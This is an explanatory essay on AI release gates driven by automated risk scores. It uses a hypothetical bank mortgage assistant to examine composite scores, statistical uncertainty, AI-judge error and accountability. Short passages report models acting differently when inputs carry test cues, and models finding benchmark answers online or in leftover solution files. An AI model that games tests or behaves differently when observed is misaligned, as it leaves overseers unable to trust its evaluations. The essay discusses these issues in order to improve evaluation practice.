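# Human oversight and accountability when automated risk scores certify AI models

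## Automated risk scores and the decision to release a model

An automated risk score is a number or grade that represents how risky an AI model is. A program computes it from the model's test results, sometimes together with other inputs. Companies that build or use AI models compute these scores before they release a model to users. Some companies base the release decision on the score alone. They set a threshold in advance that the score must reach or stay under, and build it into the release process as a gate, which blocks any model that doesn't meet it. A model that passes goes live, possibly without anyone having read any of its answers.

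The practice comes from software engineering, where teams run automatic checks on each change to a program before they ship it. These checks rely on the same input always producing the same output. Maiorano (2026) points out in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* that language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, don't meet this condition. A model asked the same question twice may give different answers, and both may be acceptable. Testers therefore ask a model many questions and report the percentage of acceptable answers, such as 94%. Someone still has to decide what percentage is high enough to pass.

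### From finished training to production

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a retail bank that builds an assistant on a language model to answer customers' mortgage questions. The assistant explains products, estimates what customers can afford and refers them to the right staff. Loan officers still make the lending decisions. The paper names no particular tests, so this section assumes that the bank runs three evaluations (tests under set conditions that yield a result) whenever its engineers finish training a new version.

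One evaluation has 500 questions, each with a single right answer, such as the current rate on a product or the minimum deposit. A program compares each reply with the bank's product catalogue. Grading by fixed rules like this is inexpensive and gives the same result for the same reply every time, but it works only when the bank can write down the right answer beforehand.

Another test has 200 invented customers, each with an income, some debts and a question about which mortgage would suit them. It has no answer key. A loan officer could read the replies, but at five minutes each that would take nearly 17 hours for every new version. The bank instead uses an AI judge, a second model that grades the assistant's answers. It gives the judge a rubric, a list of yes/no items such as "takes the customer's existing debts into account" or "does not promise that the bank will lend". *Three Ways Classical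 Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes how the judge fills in a table for $n$ responses and $K$ rubric items, with $X_{ij} = 1$ where response $i$ meets item $j$ and $X_{ij} = 0$ where it does not. The bank counts a reply as a failure if its row contains any zero. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the judge as a measuring instrument, which in effect it is. A bank that switches to a newer judge has therefore changed the test, even if it keeps the same questions and rubric.

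The last evaluation consists of 100 attempts to talk the assistant into something the bank forbids, such as discussing another customer's account. A program records how many succeed.

Say the new version gets 20 of the 500 factual questions wrong, the judge fails 12 of the 200 replies to customers, and one of the 100 attempts gets through. The failure rates are 4%, 6% and 1%. The bank cares most about bad advice, so it weights the rates and adds them up:

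$$R = 0.3 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 1 = 4.4$$

A version passes the gate if $R < 5$. This version scores 4.4, so the bank's deployment pipeline (the software that builds, tests and ships each change) releases it to customers. If the judge had marked 15 replies as failures, $R$ would have been 5.15 and the pipeline would have stopped the release.

The tests do not determine those weights. The bank could also keep the results separate instead of adding them up. Maiorano's gate requires a version to clear a separate threshold for each measure, so a strong result on one cannot make up for a weak result on another.

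### Measuring, scoring, certifying, releasing

The bank compares $R$ with 5 in one line of code, and it is easy to miss that this line combines measuring, scoring, certifying and releasing the model. The bank measured three failure rates, then used weights to combine them into a score of 4.4. Certifying the model means declaring that it meets specified requirements and is fit for a specified purpose, in this case answering mortgage questions from retail customers. Releasing it means giving those customers access.

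Scoring, certifying and releasing a model can be separate acts in practice. A best-practice document for evaluators hosted by Singapore's AI safety institute (NAAIMES, 2026) covers how to run evaluations but explicitly excludes how to interpret the results. A bank might certify a version of a model and then hold it back because the call centre is short of staff that month. It might also rush out an uncertified version to replace one that is causing problems.

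People who certify products such as kettles and water pipes have long separated testing, deciding and attesting. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) explain that a laboratory first tests the product and reports data. Someone then decides whether the data show that the product meets the requirements. A statement of conformity, called an attestation, can be issued only on the basis of that decision, so a test report alone is not an attestation. The assurance an attestation provides is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee, according to a note in the international definition, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces.

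Unlike that sequence, the bank's pipeline has no step at which anyone decides whether to release this version. Somebody made that decision for all future models when they chose the weights and the number 5.

A certification also needs an issuer. The bank can declare that its assistant meets the requirements, which is self-certification, or an independent body can declare it, which is outside certification. The standards that Carnahan and Phelps describe reserve the word "certification" for the independent kind and call the maker's own statement a supplier's declaration of conformity, but people use the word more loosely when discussing AI. An outside body is attractive because its decision is supposed to be free of commercial pressure. According to Carnahan and Phelps, the maker's own declaration is generally enough where a failure would do little harm, where the law punishes those who sell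 bad products, or where someone can get bad products off the market. The mortgage assistant only partly meets these conditions, because the bank can switch it off in minutes, but a family that has bid for a house based on its estimate cannot undo the bid as quickly.

So far, outside organisations measure AI models more than they certify them. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four of them (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. NIST is starting a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the agency warns against reading much into the early results because the first version has few datasets and tasks. Such findings can support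 a certification, which someone must still issue.

### Where scores feed release decisions

The most automatic arrangement is the gate in a software release pipeline. Maiorano built one for an assistant that answers questions about marketing data, which a company was still testing internally. Every change that engineers merged into the main code set off a run of the test suite, which in its full form grew from 59 scenarios to 133. The gate used five measures:

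| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a fault | at least 80% |
| Context kept across a multi-turn research conversation | at least 90% |
| Safety tests passed | at least 95% |
| Answers that cite a source where they need one | at least 80% |
| Response time, 95th percentile | under 15 seconds |

A version that cleared all five targets got the verdict PROMOTE. A version that fell below 70% of any target got ROLLBACK, an immediate rejection. Anything in between got HOLD, which meant that engineers would review it by hand. The gate ran 38 times in four weeks. It promoted 36 versions and rejected two, both because only half of the answers that needed a source cited one. Analysts reviewed flagged answers from time to time, but the gate never issued a HOLD, so it never sent a version to engineers for review.

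Large companies often score a whole portfolio of AI systems and projects. Weimer, Gensch and Koller describe a tool for this from their own firm, ceel.ai, in *Scaling of End-To-End Governance Risk Assessments for AI Systems*. The tool keeps an inventory of every AI system in the organisation, assesses each against the EU's AI Act and other standards, and ranks it by risk category. Technical, legal and other staff contribute to the assessment. The scores mostly reflect how an organisation develops and documents a system, rather than how the system answers test questions.

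Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reviews product changes on a much larger scale, and accounts differ on whether AI makes the decisions. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) cited internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of the company's risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire, in most cases receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements to meet, and then verify for itself that it had met them. In IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, a company representative replied that AI "is not making risk decisions at Meta" and that people remain in control. Both accounts could be accurate. If a program drafts the decision and a person can in principle overrule it, whether the program "makes" the decision depends on how often people overrule it.

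Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, use scores differently. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published safety policies, which share elements including capability thresholds. A capability threshold marks the point at which a model could help someone do severe harm, for instance by mounting a cyberattack, so a high score indicates greater risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to running automated evaluations before deployment and setting in advance the performance levels that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. OpenAI also weighs other evidence, such as attacks by human experts on the model, and reaches what it calls a "holistic judgment". It then determines whether the residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, is acceptable. Google DeepMind's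 *Frontier Safety Framework* likewise lists assessing residual risk and accepting it as separate steps.

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra is one example. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the company announced that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its safety policy. After more evaluations, it placed the model at that level on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. The "Critical" level requires stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had already reported in mid-August that the company was rewriting the policy.

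xAI, the frontier developer of the Grok models, tried something close to a bare numerical rule in a risk framework with quantitative thresholds (xAI, 2025). *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a threshold under which xAI would deploy a model if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for lying. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, it argued that the model's MASK results were no serious concern because people would use it for coding. The post objects that the rule made no exception for coding models. The replacement framework (xAI, 2026) still requires evaluations before public release, but its section on accepting risk gives no figure, and the final decision also reflects "an overall judgment". Such a judgment can take account of a poor test, unlike a fixed threshold, but it is much harder for an outsider to check.

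### Why organisations automate

Models change too often for a panel of readers to assess every release. OpenAI explains in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it can now improve models more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its evaluations have to keep up. It kept slower "deep dives" by experts, partly to check that the automated tests measure the right things. Maiorano's team went through more than 20 internal releases in four weeks, and a typical run of the gate took about seven minutes.

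Human review also takes a lot of experts' time. Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that the company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and that experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in forms before a review could start. The argument is that if a program does the first pass, experts can check its work and spend their time on new and difficult cases. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* makes the more modest claim that automated tests can be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money, though they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

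Automation also makes decisions more consistent. A program applies the same rule whether or not a launch is near, and a threshold fixed in advance commits a team before it knows the result. Weimer and colleagues and Protti all emphasize consistency, which is probably the best argument for automation, because human reviewers get tired and give way to impatient colleagues. In practice, the alternative to an automated gate may also be very little review. When Maiorano replayed the 38 runs with only the conventional software checks, all 38 versions passed, including the two bad ones.

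The critics NPR interviewed mostly accept some automation but worry about who is left to object. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, called streamlining reasonable but said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises". Meta replied that it automates only low-risk decisions and audits decisions that no person reviews. But the documents NPR saw showed that the company was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

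The sources do not settle whether an automated gate can replace a person who looks at the evidence and can refuse a release. Most of the case for automation comes from people who build, sell or run these systems. Weimer and colleagues report no trial of their tool, and Protti gives no figure for the risks that Meta's system misses. Maiorano does have data, from one product at one company. They support the claim that a gate catches some bad versions that ordinary software checks let through, which is a good reason to have one but does not show that it can replace human review.

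At the bank, the new version's risk score of 4.4 is below the threshold of 5, so it is live by evening. If it gives a customer bad advice, who is accountable for the release, when the only decision anyone made was to set the threshold months earlier? What should a person have examined between the test results and the certification, and what power should they have had to stop it? What must the bank have recorded at the time so that someone who wasn't there can judge whether the release was reasonable?

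## What a passing score shows and what it leaves open

The bank's pipeline released the new version of the mortgage assistant because 4.4 is less than 5. To get from that comparison to the conclusion that customers should have this version, the bank has to assume five things:

1. The tests measure the harm that matters.
2. The result is precise enough to tell an acceptable version from an unacceptable one.
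3. The system the bank tested is the system its customers will use.
4. That system behaves in use as it does under test.
5. The threshold marks a level of risk that someone is entitled to accept.

If one of these is false, the arithmetic can be right and the release still a mistake.

Published advice for evaluators says much more about running tests than about what to conclude from a passing score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide hosted by Singapore's AI safety institute, leaves out the second subject. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft about automated benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions that a program grades), which includes a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST released that draft in January 2026, took comments until 31 March, and does not appear to have published a final version. By November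 the agency was collecting comments on a different draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) directly requests the missing guidance, urging NIST to address evaluations that people run for certification.

### The harm that matters

The bank tests for wrong facts, unsuitable advice and successful attacks. It does not test whether the assistant treats similar customers differently because of their race, an old and well-known harm in mortgage lending.

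The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organisation, used NIST's draft to test whether language models that recommend houses steer buyers towards or away from areas according to race. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other groups also signed, NFHA reports that the highest-stakes decisions came at the start, when the evaluator chose what to measure and why. It writes that without guidance on civil rights at that point, "even a well-executed evaluation can miss the harms that matter most".

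The bank's rubric could not catch this harm because the AI judge grades one reply at a time. A reply that points a customer to an expensive product may be acceptable by itself. The problem shows up only when that reply is compared with the one given to an otherwise identical customer with a different surname. To find it, the bank would have to run the test twice with its 200 invented customers, changing only the details that suggest ethnic background, and compare each pair of replies.

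Automation makes such gaps more likely. A program can check an interest rate against a catalogue in milliseconds, but finding out whether a couple understood that an estimate is not an offer takes an interview. The International Network warns that deciding to automate pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily, and advises them to treat that decision as a separate design step. NIST has been encouraging organisations to build their own tests, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage draft method for doing so in place of "one-size-fits-all tests".

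No test suite covers everything, and a missing test should be added, but somebody has to notice the omission first. The score doesn't help with that, because $R$ would be 4.4 whether or not the assistant discriminates.

### What a composite score adds together

The bank's $R$ combines three failure rates. Other schemes combine many more inputs, and Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, give one in enough detail to take apart. They sorted more than 1,200 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, into 29 kinds of vulnerability, such as leaked personal data and false outputs. Each kind gets a likelihood $L$ from 0 to 5, based on how often the register reports it, and an impact $I$ from 1 to 5, based on the type of harm. The scheme multiplies the two, divides by the maximum of 25 and puts the result through a curve:

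$$U = 1 - e^{-k \, (L \times I)/25}$$

The constant $k$ sets how steep the curve is, and the worked examples use $k = 3$. The score is then a weighted average of $U$ and five "modifiers" that describe the system's circumstances. These are the default weights, with the values that Muhammad and colleagues assign to a public, general-purpose chatbot:

| Component | Weight | Value for a public chatbot |
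|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and impact, $U$ | 0.35 | varies by vulnerability |
| Sensitivity of the setting | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Strictness of oversight | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Technical exposure | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Public exposure | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Residual risk | 0.15 | 0.60 |

False outputs have a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 3, so $U$ is 0.763. The modifiers add 0.4375, for a total of $0.35 \times 0.763 + 0.4375 = 0.705$. There are five tiers: Minimal (below 0.30), Low (from 0.30), Moderate (from 0.50), High (from 0.70) and Critical (from 0.85). False outputs are therefore just inside the High tier.

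The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from a range around each value. Discriminatory outcomes, the top-scoring vulnerability at 0.770, had a median score of 0.769 and a 90th percentile of 0.783 across 1,000 repetitions. Muhammad and colleagues chose the ranges themselves (10% either way for likelihood and impact), so the narrow spread only shows how far the score moves if the inputs are wrong by about as much as they assumed.

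With the chatbot's modifiers fixed, the formula's highest possible score is $0.35 + 0.4375 = 0.7875$, so no vulnerability in a public chatbot can be rated Critical, however common and harmful it is. None can be rated Minimal either, since a vulnerability with a likelihood of zero still scores 0.4375. The curve flattens towards the top, although Muhammad and colleagues describe it as amplifying the worst combinations. Raising $L \times I$ from 0 to 5 adds 0.45 to $U$, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds 0.04. More important for a release decision, the default calculation doesn't use any test of the chatbot itself. It takes likelihood from incidents at other organisations, so two chatbots with the same controls get the same score even if one makes things up twice as often.

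Any average can also hide a failure. Say a model scores 0.95 on four tests and 0.40 on the fifth:

$$\frac{0.95 + 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.40}{5} = 0.84$$

The model passes a threshold of 0.80. If the fifth test measures how often the assistant refuses to reveal another customer's data, then 60% of the attempts to get that data succeeded. The model would still pass if its score on that test were 0.20. The bank's own formula has the same weakness. If three attacks out of 100 succeeded instead of one and the other results stayed the same, $R$ would rise only to 4.8.

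Averages also treat all failures on a test as equally bad. Researchers at Princeton University object to this in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) because one failure may be a wrongly formatted answer and another a deleted production database. They want evaluators to report the worst outcomes and how much failures vary in severity, along with the average.

Separate thresholds like Maiorano's avoid averaging, but each one gives an acceptable version another chance to fail. If an acceptable version has a 90% chance of clearing each of five thresholds, and the results are independent, it clears all five only 59% of the time.

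### How much of the result is luck

*Building Deployment Gates for LLMs and AI Agents in Financial Services* (De Jesus, 2026) describes a test of Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, on 150 questions about company filings. De Jesus writes for Langfuse, which sells software for testing and monitoring language models, and the project grew out of work with one of the world's five largest banks. To pass the deployment gate, the model needed 85% accuracy on numbers. It answered 122 questions correctly, or 81.3%, and failed, but a different set of questions would have given a different score.

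If the 150 questions are a random sample of the questions that users might ask, the usual approximate 95% interval for the true accuracy is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = 0.813 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.813 \times 0.187}{150}}$$

or about 75.1% to 87.6%. (An interval calculated this way contains the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions.) The threshold lies inside it, so the model may well be good enough and have drawn an unlucky set of questions. A pass would be just as uncertain. With 130 right answers the score is 86.7% and the interval runs from about 81% to 92%, which still includes plenty of values below 85%.

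The published code compares the average with the threshold and doesn't calculate an interval, so 128 correct answers are enough to pass. A bank that wanted the whole interval above 85% would have to require 135 correct answers or, for a score of 86.7%, increase the number of questions to about 1,600.

A model whose true accuracy is 83% should fail this gate, but it has roughly a one in four chance of passing. If a team tests four such versions, each on fresh questions, the chance that at least one passes is about two in three. A team that keeps adjusting a model until a version passes may therefore ship one that passed by luck.

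Smaller tests are less reliable. De Jesus reports that a prompt written for finance raised Claude Sonnet's score from 90% to 100% on a ten-question sample, an improvement of one question. The team uses the small sample for demonstrations and debugging, and counts only full runs as evidence. Requiring a perfect score doesn't solve the problem either. One of the project's systems drafts updates for clients, and a single forbidden phrase such as "guaranteed returns" fails the run. Its special test set has ten briefs, seven of which are designed to provoke a violation. A system that committed violations on 35% of such briefs would still pass all seven about one time in twenty, because $0.65^7 \approx 0.05$.

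The same calculation for the mortgage assistant, treating its three tests as independent, gives a range for $R$ of about 2.6 to 6.2. The bank's estimate of 4.4 is below 5, but its tests are too small to show that the assistant's actual $R$ is below 5.

These intervals assume that the bank cares about questions beyond those on its list. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is accuracy on the listed questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy on the wider population of similar ones. Generalized accuracy has a wider interval because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. In a comparison of 22 models, some pairs differed clearly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy. NIST's summary, *New Report*, warns that common ways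 of reporting results mix up the two or misstate the uncertainty. Customers will ask their own questions, so a release decision needs generalized accuracy. Even that interval covers only questions like those in the test, and no reanalysis of the test answers can show how the model would handle entirely different ones.

A bank doesn't always have to wait for certainty, but it does have to decide what to do when the interval extends both above and below the 85% threshold. It can require evidence that a version is good enough, or accept the version unless there is evidence that it isn't. If the bank only compares the score with 85%, it hasn't chosen between these rules.

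### When the grader is wrong

Sampling error shrinks as the bank adds questions. Errors by the AI judge do not. Suppose the judge reports that 5% of replies are failures, and the bank's limit is 6%. Suppose also that the judge catches only 60% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of good replies. If $p$ is the true failure rate, the reported rate is made up of the failures it caught and the good replies it flagged:

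$$0.05 = 0.60\,p + 0.01\,(1 - p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{0.05 - 0.01}{0.60 - 0.01} = \frac{0.04}{0.59} \approx 0.068$$

The true rate is about 6.8%, which is over the limit even though the raw figure is within it. The judge's error rates are invented for this example, but correcting for errors like these would also reverse the bank's decision. The judge failed 12 of the 200 replies to customers, or 6%. The same correction raises that to about 8.5% and increases $R$ from 4.4 to 5.6.

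The judge can also make the model look worse than it is when real failures are rare, because wrongly flagged replies then outnumber missed failures. For this judge, the two errors cancel out at a true failure rate of about 2.4%. If a bank cut its assistant's true failure rate from 7% to 1%, the reported rate would fall from 5.1% to 1.6%, which understates the improvement.

To make the correction, the bank needs to know its judge's error rates. The International Network recommends checking the judge against human grades on a representative sample, and suggests using several judges or rubrics and measuring how well they agree. The check is harder than it sounds because real failures are scarce. If loan officers read a few hundred replies and find 14 failures, of which the judge caught eight, the judge's catch rate is somewhere between roughly 33% and 79%. Using those two figures in the formula,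 with the reported rate still at 5%, the true failure rate could be anything from about 5% to nearly 13%.

The loan officers will make mistakes too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) collects studies of exam marking. In one, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one pass/fail result in 25 in a UK medical exam. In another, 28 graders with a shared rubric barely agreed. These findings come from marking students and may not carry over to mortgage advice, but they suggest that the bank should have two officers grade the same replies before it treats either one's verdict as correct.

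Tests with fixed answers can be wrong too. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. When they removed the faulty items, almost every agent predicted its own success better than the original grades had suggested. Errors can also come from the test setup. NFHA scored its housing evaluation automatically, but the scoring missed invented content and broken prompt templates, which people had to find by reading the raw data. NFHA also warns that a supplier may withdraw the judge model, and asks for a documented plan for replacing it.

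### The system that customers get

De Jesus points out that people deploy an assistant built on Claude Sonnet, not the model alone. The assistant plans, looks up evidence, uses a calculator and writes an answer. Testing the model alone can help a bank choose what to build on, but the release decision is about the whole assistant. The Langfuse team therefore tests each assistant as a complete system, which must meet several thresholds at once. The assistant that analyses company filings needs at least 85% for accuracy, 80% for keeping to the evidence, 90% for correct use of tools and 100% for compliance.

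Engineers often edit prompts, replace tools and update the documents that the assistant searches, and these changes can greatly alter the model's results. De Jesus says the big bank's manual approval process dated from a time when credit models changed twice a year. It took weeks, so the system had often changed by the time approval arrived. To address this, the team reruns the gate whenever someone promotes a new prompt to production.

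Some changes happen outside the bank. The International Network warns that two providers can serve nominally the same model with materially different capabilities. For example, one may compress the model's numbers to save money (quantisation) or let it process less text at a time. A provider can also degrade a model by accident through a faulty configuration. Averages may not reveal these problems, so the Network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences.

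For the mortgage assistant, then, "version 12 passed" is too vague to certify. The bank tested one model from one provider, with one prompt, one set of tools and that day's product catalogue. If the bank launches a new fixed-rate mortgage the next morning, the 4% failure rate on factual questions no longer describes what customers see. The bank would have to retest after every such change, which automated tests make practical.

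### Behaviour under test and in use

The right system can still behave differently once people use it. Test inputs may contain cues that they are part of a test, and the International Network lists this as a common problem in evaluations because such cues may change a model's behaviour. The bank's invented customers could contain many of these cues, such as round incomes, complete lists of debts and a single, neatly spelled question. Some models write out their reasoning, which evaluators can search for remarks about being tested, and the Network asks them to report any they find. Finding none is weak evidence that the cues had no effect, because a model may respond to them without mentioning them. How to measure such unmentioned responses is still an open research question.

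How much this matters depends on the test. An assistant seems unlikely to quote the right interest rate to invented customers and the wrong one to real ones. A difference seems more plausible in tests of restraint, such as refusing to discuss someone else's account, because a model may have learned to be especially careful with inputs that look like safety tests. The bank could rebuild some of its cases from real conversations, leaving in the typos and missing details, and compare the failure rates. A large gap would show that the invented cases are misleading, though the reason may simply be that messy questions are harder.

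A model can also get a high score in ways that won't work for customers. The Network's examples include searching the web for a benchmark's answers and finding solution files left in the test environment. De Jesus guards against a milder version. If an assistant gives the right financial ratio without using the calculator, it gets credit for the answer but fails on tool use, because lucky guesses won't stay correct across thousands of questions.

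Engineers can cause a similar problem on their own. If they study the 20 factual questions the assistant got wrong, fix those errors and run the same 500 questions again, the score will improve by more than the assistant has. The Network calls tuning on the questions used for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work, and recommends keeping a separate set that nobody looks at until the end. This mistake is easy to make when a gate runs the same questions before every release.

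Most tests also leave open whether a model is consistent. They count how often it is right on a single try, but a deployed model gets the same question repeatedly in slightly different words. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and closely related versions of a task. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

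Those figures are not everyday failure rates, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which a text-based mortgage assistant doesn't need. But the Princeton researchers found the same kind of gap by a different method. In more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, agents often produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions, and a harmless rewording of the instructions could make them fail. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly.

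If the assistant gets 4% of questions wrong, it matters to the bank whether those errors are all on one topic. If the assistant always fails on bridging loans and nothing else, the bank can send those questions to a person. If the errors are random, the bank can't tell which questions to send, and a customer who asks five has about an 18% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. NIST AI 800-3 gives an example in which a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments are valid, but their results on repeated tries at the same question were more consistent for the table problems. Evaluators can detect this difference only by asking each question several times, which makes the test more expensive.

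### The level of risk someone may accept

Better tests would help with the problems described so far, but they would not determine where to set the threshold. Suppose perfect tests showed that exactly 6% of the bank assistant's advice is unsuitable. If 10,000 customers ask for advice each month, 600 of them get unsuitable advice. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much those customers lose, what they would have done without the assistant, how much the other 9,400 gain, and whether it is fair for some customers to bear losses so that others can have quicker answers. Two directors could agree on every measurement and still disagree about the release because they hold different values.

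One way to try to avoid this is to set the threshold at human performance. If the bank's own staff give unsuitable advice 8% of the time, an assistant that does so 6% of the time looks like an improvement. That is a good argument for release, but it holds only if matching the staff is good enough and the assistant's errors are comparable to theirs. An assistant can repeat one mistake to thousands of people before anyone notices, and it may fail different customers than the staff do.

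The bank could also try to calculate the threshold, releasing any version whose expected benefits exceed its expected harms. Somebody would have to decide how much weight to give a family's lost deposit and whether the bank's savings on staff can make up for it. The calculation doesn't remove these judgments, but it is useful because it makes them explicit.

An outside authority can also set the number. The Princeton researchers cite aviation, where aircraft systems must meet reliability targets that depend on how serious a failure would be, and they would like AI evaluations to work similarly. The manufacturer then doesn't choose the number, which gives it a legitimacy that a company's own figure lacks, but the authority still has to decide how many failures the public should accept.

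CORTEX shows how easily such a decision can be mistaken for a technical setting. Muhammad and colleagues let an organisation tune $k$, the steepness of the curve, to its "risk appetite". With $k = 3$, false outputs in a public chatbot score 0.705 and count as High risk, which calls for continuous monitoring and internal audits. With $k = 2$, they score 0.653 and count as Moderate, which "may trigger control reviews". Only the organisation's tolerance for risk has changed, and someone who sees just the tier on a dashboard couldn't tell.

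De Jesus gives no reason for the 85% threshold. A model that gets 15 of every 100 answers wrong would pass, yet De Jesus also writes that a wrong number that reaches a client is a reportable incident in financial services. The threshold is compatible with that standard only if someone checks the answers before clients see them. The Princeton researchers similarly say that 90% accuracy may be suitable for a tool that assists a person but inadequate for one that acts alone. So the bank cannot choose a threshold until it has decided how people will use the system, and it should reconsider the threshold if that use changes.

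The project's code and screenshots use the word "certification", but De Jesus explains in the post that this was an internal name, that the pipeline issues no certificate, and that accountable people still have to sign off. The mortgage bank has neither a sign-off nor an overall judgement like OpenAI's. It has a 5 in the pipeline's code, and that line doesn't show why someone chose the number or whether they had the authority to accept the risk.

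## Responsibility, accountability and liability as three different things

Suppose a couple ask the bank's mortgage assistant what they can afford, and mention their car payments. The assistant leaves out those payments and gives too high an estimate, and the couple bid for a house. A loan officer later turns them down, and they lose their deposit. When they ask who is responsible, they may want to know whose actions led to the loss, who deserves blame, whose job it was to prevent it, who has to explain it to them, or who has to pay. These questions can have different answers, and some may have none.

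### Five meanings of "responsible"

The right-hand column gives an example of each notion without the other four.

| Notion | Meaning | On its own |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | A person's act or omission helped to bring about the outcome | A friend recommends the assistant to the couple |
| Moral responsibility | A person deserves blame for doing wrong | An engineer learns by chance that the assistant ignores car payments and keeps quiet; a colleague fixes the fault before release, and nobody finds out that she knew |
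| Role responsibility | A person's position carries a duty | A new head of testing takes over the question set, and nothing has gone wrong yet |
| Accountability | A person has to explain and justify conduct, their own or their organisation's, to someone who can question it and impose consequences | A new chief executive has to explain to a regulator a release that happened under the previous one |
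| Liability | The law requires a person or organisation to bear the consequences of harm | An insurer has to pay the couple's claim against the bank |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often conflate responsibility with liability, and asking only who must pay leaves out much that matters. The bank could refund the deposit without finding out why the assistant ignored the car, and the next couple would get the same bad estimate. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) adds that liability may be a weak incentive for a company that can easily afford to pay.

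### Who has to explain, and to whom

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about the institutions of the European Union, gives the most widely used definition of accountability. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The consequences can be a fine, a veto or just bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them. For example, an ombudsman who can't give orders still counts as a forum if parliament acts on the findings.

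Some scholars think explaining and debating are enough for accountability, but Bovens includes consequences in the definition because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely offering information. At the bank, this is the difference between a risk committee that can withdraw a version and an ethics panel whose questions the engineers are free to ignore.

Publishing the score doesn't create accountability either. If the bank put $R$ on its website every week, anyone could see it, but nobody would have to justify the weights or answer questions about them. Bovens treats openness as a precondition for accountability, because a forum needs information to work with. Consulting customers before a launch also isn't accountability, because an actor gives account after the fact. However, people who expect questions later often behave differently beforehand.

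An organisation usually has to answer to several forums with different standards. A court asks whether the release was legal, and an auditor asks whether the bank followed its own procedure. The couple want to know why the assistant ignored their car, which they can't learn from a clean audit.

The pipeline can't be the actor in this relationship. It can log that a score of 4.4 is below the threshold of 5, but it can't justify that threshold or face consequences if the threshold was badly chosen.

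### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that some harm done by machines leaves nobody to blame. The argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it operates, so its maker and its operator can neither predict nor control what it does in a particular situation.
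3. Nobody else has that control or knowledge either.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible for what the machine does in that situation.

In one example, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but could not have predicted this wait. Matthias thinks that giving up such machines is unrealistic, so society has to find a way to deal with the gap.

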